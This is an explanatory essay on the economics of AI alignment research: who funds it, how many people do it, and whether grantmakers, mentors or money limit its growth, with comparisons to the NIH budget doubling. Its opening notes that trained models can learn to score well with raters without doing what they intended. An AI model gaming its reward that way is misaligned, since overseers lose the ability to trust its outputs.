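# Money, people and recruitment in AI alignment research

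## What alignment research is, who does it and who pays for it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. It is needed because developers train modern AI models instead of writing down their behaviour rule by rule. Training rewards the outputs that human raters or other models score highly, and a model can learn to score well without doing what the raters wanted. Checking a model's work also gets harder as models improve, because people are poor judges of work they could not have done themselves.

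Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have studied debate, for example, a technique in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The judge, a person or a weaker model, picks a winner, and the verdict serves as the reward in training. If false claims are harder to defend than to expose, the honest side should win more often, and a weak judge could then supervise a strong system. To test this, researchers hide information from the judge, such as the text the question is about, and compare how often the judge answers correctly with and without the debate.

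AI safety is the wider field of preventing harm from AI. It includes alignment research, testing models for dangerous abilities, guarding them against theft, and policy. A team that measures whether a model could help someone build a weapon is doing AI safety but not alignment research. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. Alignment and capabilities research overlap. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began largely as alignment research and is now a standard step in making a commercial chatbot.

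How much of AI safety counts as alignment research depends on the definition. Nguyen and Barnett's *PSA* (2026), a forum post by two people who work in AI safety but not on alignment, counts only work that directly tries to align superintelligent systems. They could name only the Alignment Research Center (a nonprofit), parts of Google DeepMind, probably one newly announced organisation, and some scattered academics and independents. One respondent put the number of people doing "direct alignment work" at a few hundred, including those who work on today's models in the expectation that the lessons will carry over. Published totals for money and staff mostly cover AI safety as a whole, so they overstate what goes to alignment under either definition.

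Alongside the research, some organisations do field-building, which is work meant to enlarge or improve a research field through recruiting, training, events and career advice. MATS, for instance, runs a paid training fellowship in which newcomers do research under an experienced mentor, and BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, an August 2026 career guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, credits such projects with making the field's growth possible.

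### Where the work happens

Frontier companies (those that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) have their own alignment teams. Their staff can work on models that nobody outside has seen, but they do not publish everything they learn. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR do research and testing outside the companies. Universities host research groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Some governments have set up institutes, the best known being the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has had an alignment team. Other researchers work independently, typically living on small grants for some months at a time while they pursue a project or prepare for a job.

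People move between these places. In June 2026, researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a smaller research group, started a large nonprofit. In their launch announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the founders say that the companies' experimental programmes are unlikely to show, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that things will go well. They plan to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once, any of which could fail, in the hope that one success would give that confidence in advance. They also want AI systems to do much of the research, and they favour theory partly because they think a proof, or even part of one, would help them choose among automated lines of work better than experimental results would.

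### Who pays

According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, from August 2026, Coefficient is the nonprofit Resolution's only funder at first, and Resolution's founders hope to raise larger sums from a mixture of sources later. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient's grantmakers find and assess projects and recommend which ones to fund.

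Other foundations and funds are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund has specialised in small grants to individuals. Up to 2023 its median grant was about $23,000, compared with about $265,000 for Open Philanthropy's grants in AI safety. Wealthy individuals also give directly. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave $4 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2021.

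Companies pay mostly for their own staff, out of revenue and investors' money, and governments pay for their institutes and for research at universities. Funders often support the same work jointly. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* offered researchers grants of up to £1 million each, with backing from an international group of public and private bodies. One backer was OpenAI, which announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it was giving the project $7.5 million. It argued that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that some research should happen outside the companies. Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation put into AI safety research for 2023 and 2024. It can therefore be hard to say whether a given researcher's funding is public, corporate or philanthropic.

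### Origins in effective altruism

The field relies heavily on philanthropy partly because of its ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of the movement's members concluded that this meant reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and that advanced AI was a leading source of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were working on the question by 2005, slightly before the movement began, with little money and few staff. Effective altruism brought donors and young recruits. Open Philanthropy, whose founders were close to the movement, began making AI grants in 2015, and 80,000 Hours steered graduates towards the subject. The connection also caused problems. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune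 of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, granted roughly $32 million for AI safety in about half a year. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund closed, and some recipients had to return their grants. Many people in the field today have no tie to the movement, but the largest donor and much of the recruiting network still date from this period.

### How the money has grown

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to figures 80,000 Hours uses. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Muehlhauser (2026), a managing director at Coefficient, gives a similar number in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*: about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures during the year, plus money from dozens of other donors Coefficient advises.

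The figures for different years don't measure exactly the same thing. The $9 million evidently excludes a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy made in March 2017 to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. The 2025 figure covers a single funder, which shared it privately with 80,000 Hours and is also 80,000 Hours' main source of money. The growth is still large after any adjustment for these differences. Open Philanthropy spent about $73 million on AI safety in 2022, and its giving rose more than fivefold over the next three years. 80,000 Hours estimated that all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion, and Coefficient's planned giving for 2026 is more than a fifth of that. Staff of AI companies, many of them newly rich from their shares, may soon add much more.

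None of this includes what the companies spend on their own safety teams. A rough count from 2026 found about 370 safety staff at four frontier companies. If each person costs $400,000 to $600,000 a year in pay, overheads and computing, the four companies together spend roughly $150 million to $220 million a year. The headcount and the cost per person are both uncertain, and the cost estimate may well be too low by now.

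### How many people there are

Estimates of the field's workforce are less reliable than estimates of its funding. The commonly used figures come from Stephen McAleese, who counted in full-time equivalents. *Estimating the current and future number of AI safety researchers* (2022) put the total at about 400, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) raised it to about 1,100, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in other work.

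For the later count, McAleese searched for organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then went through their websites, staff profiles and publications. The number for each organisation was an informed guess. In the earlier count, for example, McAleese put the Leverhulme Centre, a research institute at Cambridge, at 5 because many of the 7 senior research fellows and 14 research fellows it listed also worked elsewhere. The frontier companies do not publish staff lists, so McAleese used their research agendas and papers, and included only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

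A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought the 2025 count's figure for the center was far too low and suggested about 18 technical staff. The same reader pointed out that the count was missing several Chinese groups, and that many academics do safety research without calling it that or belonging to a safety organisation. McAleese agreed that the count had left out staff who spend part of their time on safety.

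The growth rate is at least as uncertain as the totals. Some of the rise from 400 to 1,100 comes from a longer list of organisations. McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21 per cent a year for technical staff, which would have raised the 2022 figure of 300 to only about 530 by 2025. But that fit treats every organisation as having had its present staff since the day it opened, which inflates the figures for early years and makes growth look slower than it was.

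In May 2026 a reader of Muehlhauser's article extended the trend and got about 1,400 people. A Coefficient grantmaker, speaking personally, had no better number but replied that this one was probably too low, because the 2025 count had missed company staff and university researchers whose work is relevant to safety.

Olson (2026) made a newer, rough count of safety staff at the companies alone in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column from March. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short second-hand summary, gives the count as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI reportedly two or three. The summary notes that the column doesn't define "safety", so the total may include people who moderate content or write policy as well as alignment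 researchers. Even so, the count lends some support to the grantmaker's complaint, since 373 people would be more than half of the roughly 600 technical workers McAleese found in the whole field.

By any of these counts, the field is tiny compared with the industry it studies. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an earlier essay, gave a rough guess of 300 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, at a time when OpenAI had around 400 staff and seven people on its main alignment team. The ratio inside the companies has improved since then, if Olson's tally is even roughly right. Outside them, the gap is still large. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million advertisements for jobs developing AI systems in the United States between January 2010 and February 2026. This figure counts advertisements rather than workers, but the safety field has a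 few thousand people at most.

A field of perhaps one or two thousand people now has more than a billion dollars a year to spend, which raises three questions. Is the field currently limited by money or by the supply of people who can do the research, supervise it and decide what to fund? How does money arriving this quickly affect which topics researchers choose and why people join? And how can the field recruit well beyond the circles it started in without driving away the people it needs or losing sight of its aim?

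## How to tell whether money or people is the limit

A binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise output now, while more of the other inputs would not. Whether money or people is the binding constraint on alignment research depends on how much research the next dollar would add and how much the next person would. Total funding and headcount don't settle this. A field with a billion dollars is still short of money if good projects are ready to start and nobody can pay for them. Similarly, adding a researcher to a small field helps little if nobody has time to supervise the newcomer.

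### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers and assumes that every researcher produces the same amount of work. A field has $300 million a year to spend, and each researcher costs $300,000 in pay, overheads and computing. The field's 40 grantmakers, who choose what to fund, can each award $6 million a year. Junior researchers need supervision, and the field's 120 mentors can each supervise four.

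| Input | What the field has | Researchers it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $300 million | 1,000 |
| Grantmakers | 40, placing $240 million between them | 800 |
| Mentors | 120, with 480 juniors | 600 |

The field therefore has 600 researchers, the smallest of the three figures. They cost $180 million, so $120 million goes unspent. Another $50 million from a donor would only add to this surplus, and a new grantmaker would find no team to fund. One more mentor would add five researchers, the mentor and four juniors. Another hundred keen graduates would not add any, because the existing mentors have no room for them.

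Mentors are the limit until there are 160 of them and 800 researchers in all. At that point grantmakers are funding as many people as they can, so additional mentors can't get their teams funded. Each new grantmaker then allows 20 more people to be funded, as long as there are spare mentors. Money becomes the limit only when the field has at least 50 grantmakers and 200 mentors. It then has 1,000 researchers and no unspent money, and each extra $300,000 supports one more researcher.

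Which limit comes first depends on how much one grantmaker or one mentor can handle. If a grantmaker could place only $4 million a year, all 40 together could fund 533 people, and grantmakers would be the limit from the start. So two people who agree on every total can still disagree about the binding constraint because their guesses about these capacities differ.

### When higher pay attracts more people

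Fixed ratios are too strict. A researcher at a company might leave to run a nonprofit team for better pay, and a mentor with a good assistant might take a fifth junior. Suppose employers in the example raise the cost of each researcher by 10 per cent, to $330,000, and the better pay attracts six more mentors. The field now has 630 researchers, including 126 mentors, at a total cost of about $208 million. The extra 30 people have cost $28 million, or roughly $930,000 each, because about $18 million went on raises for the 600 already there.

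In this version, more money again brings in researchers, but it is an expensive way to get them. How expensive depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is *e*, a 1 per cent rise in total spending increases the number of researchers by about *e*/(1 + *e*) per cent, and the rest goes into higher pay. In the example *e* is 0.5, so only a third of the growth in spending goes towards more researchers. That share would be zero if the elasticity were zero, and three-quarters if it were 3.

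Whether money or people is the limit is partly an empirical question. When spending on a field rises, researchers can check how much of the increase goes to higher pay and how much to hiring more people.

### How much research money goes into scientists' pay

In the 1990s, economists asked whether money or people limited government-funded science. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, starts from the identity *E* = *N* × *w*, where *E* is research spending, *N* is the number of scientists and *w* is their average wage. If *N* is fixed, a subsidy can only raise *w*. People in a single laboratory can easily miss this, because their laboratory can always use a grant to hire. But if the total number of scientists is fixed, the new hires come from other laboratories, and research as a whole does not grow.

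Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested whether federal research spending raises researchers' pay. Most research spending goes on pay, so Goolsbee compared wages from the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households, with changes in federal research spending. Romer gives the results for the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, when federal research spending rose by 11 per cent relative to the size of the economy. By Goolsbee's estimates, this raised physicists' wages by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article on the findings, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such rise. This is evidence against a general rise in engineers' pay.

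Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, because they count higher pay as more research. Firms with no federal money also had to pay the higher wages, so they could afford less research of their own.

Federal spending was only part of what employed physicists, so dividing 6.2 by 11 doesn't give the exact share of new money that went into pay. The figures also describe the short run. Romer considers whether supply might catch up eventually, but doubts that American universities would let it. One reason was that students had little idea what scientists earned. Romer had an assistant request application packs from 60 leading science and engineering graduate programmes, and none of them supplied graduates' salaries, even after a follow-up, whereas seven of ten business schools included theirs in the pack.

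The supply of scientists and engineers did respond when they could come from abroad. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates awarded each year in the United States rose from about 12,500 to 19,000. The number earned by Americans rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number earned by foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. A field's supply of people therefore responds more when the field can recruit from a pool much larger than itself. Alignment research is small enough to benefit from this, if people outside the field can learn the work and want to do it.

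### A boom in medical research, and what followed

The budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of academic biomedical research, grew from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. This was a 66 per cent increase after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. Congress and the Bush administration then kept the budget almost flat, and by 2007 its real value had fallen about 11 per cent from its 2004 peak. This is one of the best-studied cases of a research field's funding growing quickly and then stalling.

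Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley (2015), in *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, studied postdocs, researchers with a doctorate in temporary posts. They used data on 3,669 postdocs from national surveys in 1995, before the doubling, and in 2001 and 2003. To remove trends that affected everyone, they subtracted the change among postdocs in other fields from the change among biomedical postdocs, a method called difference-in-differences. The extra money kept biomedical postdocs in their posts about six months longer, but did not significantly change the number of papers each of them published.

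The average hid a difference between groups. American citizens stayed about eight months longer and published no more than before. Foreigners with permanent residence did not stay significantly longer, but published about 44 per cent more. The last survey was in 2003, so these results cover the boom but not the freeze. The publication figures also measure the number of papers, not their quality. People probably stayed longer because they were waiting for permanent jobs, which had not grown in number as temporary ones had.

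Newcomers responded strongly to the better market. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) found that a 1 per cent rise in biomedical scientists' relative wages was associated with about 3.4 per cent more people starting doctorates. Each extra NIH-funded student place brought in about one more student. The study has yearly data only for 1999 to 2010, so the exact size of the wage response is uncertain, though the timing is less so. Students reacted to the job market they saw when they enrolled, but a doctorate typically took more than five years, and the new graduates arrived just as funding stalled. Economists call this a cobweb pattern, in which high pay draws in trainees, who finish together and push pay down, which puts off the next group.

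Freeman and Van Reenen (2008), in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, explain the damage with the accelerator model, which economists use for investment in machines. The number of researchers a field can employ depends on the size of its budget, but the number it hires depends on how fast that budget is growing. A field of 1,000 people that loses 50 a year to other work hires 150 a year while it grows by 100. If its budget stops growing, it hires only 50, a fall of two-thirds without any cut to the budget. The training programmes set up during the boom still produce 150 new researchers a year.

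NIH's budget did shrink in real terms. Between 2003 and 2006 the agency maintained the real value of its awards but cut the number of new ones by 20 per cent. Researchers facing worse odds sent in more applications, which lowered the odds further, and by 2007 they were submitting about two proposals for every award. NIH's own laboratories cut the number of their lead scientists by 9 per cent. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, a later study of early-career researchers, describes success rates falling to historic lows between 2003 and 2013, though it attributes this partly to the 2008 recession and the federal budget cuts of 2013. Young scientists suffered most, since they had trained for jobs that were no longer being created. Some of their troubles began before the doubling, as the average age at which a scientist won a first major NIH grant was already rising in the 1980s. It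 reached 42.9 in 2005.

There is some evidence that the boom also made research more cautious. Lerchenmueller (2018), in *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, studied 14,547 scientists. The study matched scientists who won their first major NIH grant before the doubling, and others who won theirs towards its end, with similar scientists who had not yet won one. Relative to these comparison groups, the late winners published 14 per cent fewer papers in the five years after their award, and their papers got 16 per cent fewer citations and were 9 per cent less novel. The drop was largest among the most capable scientists. Lerchenmueller argues that easier money made safe, average projects more attractive to them. But some of the caution may have come from the freeze that followed, because most of the late winners' five years fell within it, when they had poor odds of renewing their grants.

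Freeman and Van Reenen recommend growing gradually, because doubling a field's growth rate more than doubles its costs. If disruption rises with the square of the speed, adding 200 people in one year is twice as disruptive as adding 100 in each of two years. They also suggest that universities hold back part of each grant to keep researchers employed when budgets level off. They accept that a sudden increase is sometimes right. Many funders of alignment research would say theirs is such a case, because they expect very powerful AI soon and a researcher who arrives in 2032 may be too late.

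### What employers said a recent hire was worth

Until 2022, most of the debate about talent and money in AI safety took place within effective altruism and covered the whole movement. The idea that people were scarcer than money spread after Todd (2015) put it to would-be donors and job-seekers in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. 80,000 Hours, which published the article, then tried to measure the gap. For *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), it asked leaders of the movement's organisations how much money they would need to make up for a typical recent hire being unavailable to anyone for three years. It repeated the survey in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018).

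| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Median value of a recent senior hire | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Median value of a recent junior hire | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| How far talent holds the organisation back (average, 0 to 4) | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| How far funding holds it back (average, 0 to 4) | 1.1 | 1.5 |

In the 2017 survey, leaders also thought that twice the funding over three years would let them do 28 per cent more good, and that twice the pool of good applicants would let them do 49 per cent more, with larger organisations given more weight. In 2018, eighteen people answered a question closer to alignment: how much should Open Philanthropy pay to bring into the community one person able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute? The median estimate was $2.5 million.

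High valuations of recent hires can be plausible. *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (80,000 Hours, 2019) gives the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that then had about 25 staff and directed around $100 million a year. That is about $4 million per employee each year, so someone who made its recommendations a few per cent better could be worth millions over three years.

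The surveys are weak evidence about whether money or people is the limit, and 80,000 Hours later advised against relying on the numbers. The samples were small, with 24 answers on senior hires in 2017 and 27 in 2018, and only some respondents worked on AI. Most respondents seem to have answered from instinct in a minute or two, and in 2018 some may have had the previous year's results in mind. The figures are also unstable, as the median for a senior hire tripled in a year while the average fell from $8.2 million to $7.4 million.

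A deeper problem is that the question asks about keeping someone whom the employer has already found, trained and learned to trust. An employer deciding whether to recruit still has to do all of that, and may end up with someone worse. The answers also depend on both how much the organisation values the employee and how much it values extra money. If an organisation can raise money whenever it likes, another million dollars is worth little to it, so it will quote a huge price for any decent employee. That would mean it has enough money, but not that good people are unusually scarce.

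80,000 Hours eventually withdrew the word "talent" as well. In *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* it argued that problems lack specific skills and are rarely short of talent in general, and in April 2019 it added a notice to its older articles saying that the term had caused confusion. In the surveys, many organisations had already rated themselves as not badly short of either talent or funding, and 80,000 Hours suggested that a lack of ideas or "management capacity" might be holding them back. The skills that leaders most often expected their own organisations to need were operations and management.

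### From plenty to scarcity and back

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund seemed to end whatever shortage of money there was. It made AI safety grants at a rate of about $64 million a year, while Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $85 million that whole year. For a few months, perhaps three-quarters more money was available than there would otherwise have been. People left jobs to start organisations or do research, while others argued about whether the movement had begun to spend too lavishly.

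When FTX collapsed in November, its funding disappeared but most of the people stayed. More applicants were competing for about as much funding as before the boom, so funders could reject projects they would have backed that spring. One participant later guessed that hundreds of people had changed careers who would not have done so without FTX, but nobody seems to have counted them. The pattern is similar to that of the NIH doubling, though the evidence is far thinner and the Future Fund's boom ended within ten months.

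In the worked example, a budget cut can quickly change the limit from people to money. If the field's budget falls from $300 million to $150 million, it can pay for only 500 of its 600 researchers. Adding a mentor would then not increase the number of researchers, even though the mentors and grantmakers are as capable as before. Anyone who had given up a well-paid job because "talent is the bottleneck" would find that this was no longer true.

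People still ask what hires are worth, despite doubts about the question. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked 25 people at a gathering of effective altruism's leaders a version of it, alongside questions about funding. By then money was becoming plentiful again, as Coefficient Giving expanded its spending on AI safety. The argument in 2026 is therefore more specific than it was in 2015. Muehlhauser thinks the field is desperately short of grantmakers, and others point to mentors, managers or founders. These are all shortages of people, but a campaign to attract more graduates would not ease any of them for years.

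Today's abundant funding could also end, because it depends heavily on one foundation, and the further billions that people hope for depend on the share prices of AI companies. A fellow who starts training in 2026 may face a different job market by the time they finish, as the biomedical students did. But caution conflicts with speed. In the 2018 survey, half the respondents would have given up two suitable hires in two years' time to have one immediately, an impatience that 80,000 Hours found astonishing. Funders who feel that way will keep expanding quickly, but they can at least limit the damage by telling recruits how long the money is certain to last and by keeping reserves for a bad year.

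### Why employers report shortages and reject hundreds of people

In February 2026 a reader of *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a post about strong candidates who could not find work, complained that there weren't enough jobs for even half of the good people who wanted to work on AI. The reader asked whether the field needs more people at all if organisations can't absorb more staff, or whether it needs more jobs first. Applicants have complained about this for years. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2019 that any one application to an effective altruist organisation had a less than 10 per cent chance of succeeding, with perhaps 20 to 40 jobs opening in a year.

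The simplest explanation is that the people the field lacks are not the people it turns away. If 2,000 people apply for the 480 junior places in the worked example, the mentors reject 1,520 of them. The mentors can still truthfully say that the field lacks people, because too few can do the mentors' own work. MATS, the training fellowship, was in a similar position in the summer of 2023, when it had 460 applicants for about 60 places.

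Once management time is counted, candidates differ more in their value to an employer than their output suggests. 80,000 Hours gives the example of three candidates who would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and who would each take up $100,000 worth of a manager's time. After that cost, the first is worth $50,000 to the employer, the second $10,000 and the third nothing. The first produces 36 per cent more than the second but is worth five times as much. So an employer may be desperate to hire the first and reasonably refuse to hire the third, even though the third is capable and would be useful almost anywhere with management time to spare.

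Employers also struggle to tell candidates apart. When Open Philanthropy recruited research analysts in 2018, Muehlhauser reported that even after a long application process, it usually took about two months of working alongside people to see who suited the job. Because each trial takes up the time of senior staff, who are already scarce, and a bad hire can do more harm than an empty post, employers reject some people who would have done well.

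A stricter definition of a shortage would prevent some of the confusion. The blogger agent18, in *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, borrows one from an effective altruist reference site. Under this definition, an organisation is short of talent if it has the money for more staff, has been actively hiring for a year and has found nobody suitable. An employer that gets hundreds of applications and fills its posts in a month is not short of talent in this sense, however highly it values its staff. It may lack managers or the money to create more posts, but another applicant will mostly displace someone slightly worse.

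One weakness of the test is that it covers only the posts an organisation has today. A junior researcher who takes up a mentor's time this year may be mentoring four juniors a few years later. 80,000 Hours thought that much of the value of junior hires might come from this growth, and that employers could easily overlook it. If so, organisations that hire only enough juniors for current projects will remain short of senior people, and more money could help if it paid experienced researchers to spend more time training juniors.

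## Why donated money waits for grantmakers, founders and managers

Before donated money can pay a researcher, a grantmaker has to find a project, decide it deserves funding and win approval for it. Somebody then has to start or expand an organisation, hire its staff and run it. Large funders say money is going unspent because too few people can do these jobs.

### From idea to payment

Many funders publish a request for proposals, which describes the work they want and invites people to apply. According to 80,000 Hours, one request can bring in 500 projects. Grantmakers also go to conferences, read new research, and ask people with interesting ideas what they would do with a million dollars.

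The grantmaker then judges the plan. Funders of global health work often calculate the expected benefit of each dollar. In AI safety, grantmakers rely more on experience, colleagues' opinions and the results of similar grants, though they may still estimate something narrow, such as the chance that Congress passes a bill.

Judging the people is harder. Applicants have an incentive to make themselves look good, so the grantmaker also talks to their former colleagues and to neutral experts. 80,000 Hours describes a composite case, based on several real ones, of an applicant whose last project collapsed because they screamed at subordinates. The applicant has since taken anger management training and seems to get on with a new team. The grantmaker has to decide whether to take the risk and, if so, how to watch for trouble. Proposals that other funders have turned down need similar care, because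 those funders may have had good reasons.

Grantmakers can also change a proposal. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes asking applicants to expand one part of a budget and shrink another, to hire for a role they hadn't considered, or to accept that the second half of the money depends on meeting milestones. Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years of making grants in AI governance.

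Next, the grantmaker writes a recommendation for senior colleagues or for the donor, who usually knows less about the field. Someone also has to check that the funder can legally make the payment. This takes about as much work for a small grant as for a large one, and more if the money goes abroad or to an individual. After payment, the grantmaker may talk to the recipient every other week or once a year, and eventually decides whether to renew the grant.

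The grantmaking process can take weeks or months. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals worth about $10 million, Astralis Foundation promises a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight. A keen funder can move much faster. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Other proposals wait because nobody has time to read them properly, and Hazell regularly saw promising ones sit in the queue too long or get rejected for this reason. Hazell spent about a third of the job on other work, such as advising grantees, writing strategy memos and hiring.

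### Recruiting a founder for a project nobody has proposed

Grantmakers call assessing applications passive grantmaking. In active grantmaking, they look for an important gap that no applicant has offered to fill, outline a project to fill it and persuade someone to lead it. Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* mentions dozens of projects that Coefficient would like someone to start, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors.

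Sometimes the right organisation already exists. While at Coefficient, Hazell noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start one to teach practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and Hazell's advice and a grant convinced it to go ahead. In other cases the grantmaker has to find a leader. One grantmaker travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run an AI safety organisation.

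All this takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications or renewing grants, and the same people do both kinds of work. When Open Philanthropy opened a call for proposals in AI governance, it warned that it might have to pause the call if it lacked the staff to assess the proposals. The organization, now called Coefficient, later closed the call so that its grantmakers could spend more time recruiting founders.

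### Evidence that staff limit spending

In a 20-minute estimate made with low confidence in March 2026, Hazell put the number of people worldwide who investigate and recommend AI safety grants at the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs raises the number to perhaps 70 to 90. If the first group places $1 billion in a year, each person is responsible for about $17 million to $33 million.

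Coefficient's own figures for how much money a grantmaker moves vary widely. A hiring notice from Coefficient Giving (2026) gives an average of over $10 million a year per grantmaker. Muehlhauser expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Muehlhauser says hiring one fewer person usually leaves that money in an account for another year. But a new hire may increase total grants by less than the amount they handle, since busy colleagues might have granted some of it anyway.

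Staff numbers have grown more slowly than the money. Hazell found from archived staff lists that Coefficient's programme staff for global catastrophic risks, a category that includes biosecurity, grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Its AI safety giving rose more than fivefold over about the same period.

The best single case is Coefficient's technical AI safety team, which tripled in size in about a year. Its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and the team reported no fall in quality. If good projects had been the limit, the new grantmakers would be expected to struggle to find any or to fund worse ones. But a funder that decides to spend more will raise its budget and hire at the same time, so the two can grow together even if hiring didn't make the extra spending possible. The team was also judging its own recent grants,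 and research can take years to prove useful or useless.

Spending has since grown much faster than staff could have. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in August 2026, compared with $351 million in all of 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Some of these commitments cover several years, so the comparison exaggerates the change in yearly spending. Coefficient has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Its grants have also become much larger. Most of its grants over $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026, including the one to Resolution and another of over $70 million over two years to Redwood Research.

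A grantmaker's capacity is therefore much more flexible than the fixed $6 million a year in the worked example. A large grant to a known team takes little more time than a small one. A lack of staff limits how many new projects a funder can examine or create more than how much money it can commit. Coefficient still describes staff time as its main constraint.

### If money is idle, why are known organisations short of it?

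Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes assessed grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, challenged Muehlhauser's claim in May 2026. He named five organisations, including METR, MATS and Apollo Research, that could absorb an extra $10 million and do some good with it even by Coefficient's standards, and asked why they shouldn't get the money if it was sitting idle for lack of staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund seemed to manage this by temporarily hiring people who know the field. They look into applicants for a month or two, then give out millions of dollars, largely to groups that seem good and underfunded. Alexander argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this works and is easy, and that if it is hard, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

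Muehlhauser replied that an organisation Coefficient likes can lack money for several reasons. It may want to depend less on Coefficient, but money from other donors is scarcer. Its plans for extra money may be worthwhile but fall below Coefficient's minimum return. It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient can't check every grantee's new plans every few months. Or it may be in the queue for a grant renewal.

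Only the last two reasons involve a lack of staff. An organisation whose plans fall below the bar, or that wants other donors, would still be short of money however many grantmakers Coefficient had. Muehlhauser didn't discuss the five groups individually, so outsiders can't tell which reasons apply to each. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the groups, most within the past year, though perhaps not as generously as Alexander had in mind.

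Muehlhauser replied that many of the part-time assessors' grants go to groups Coefficient already supports. In some other cases, Muehlhauser knew something specific that counted against a grantee, and wondered whether assessors with more time would have made the same decision. The main reply was that Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund need staff for different work. As far as Muehlhauser knew, nearly all of the Fund's grants go to applicants, whereas the people Muehlhauser's team was hiring would spend most of their time developing strategy and recruiting founders.

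This narrows the claim considerably. Part-time assessors can move money quickly to established groups, and Coefficient is mainly short of people who can create new groups. An earlier comment by Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, is consistent with this. Favaloro agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back the organisation's technical work, but added that the team found surprisingly few excellent, ready-to-start opportunities when it looked for ones it was missing.

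The value of another grantmaker then depends largely on how well active grantmaking works. One of Muehlhauser's readers said they would want much more evidence of this before joining, because most field-building is hard, and suggested funding ordinary field-building instead. Muehlhauser reports strong success so far but gives no figures, and Hazell says many of the most impressive cases are too sensitive to describe. MATS is one of the best-known public successes. Open Philanthropy gave the programme its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some students. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 at a time. But the students came up with the programme themselves, so MATS is better evidence for backing unproven applicants than for inventing projects and finding people to lead them.

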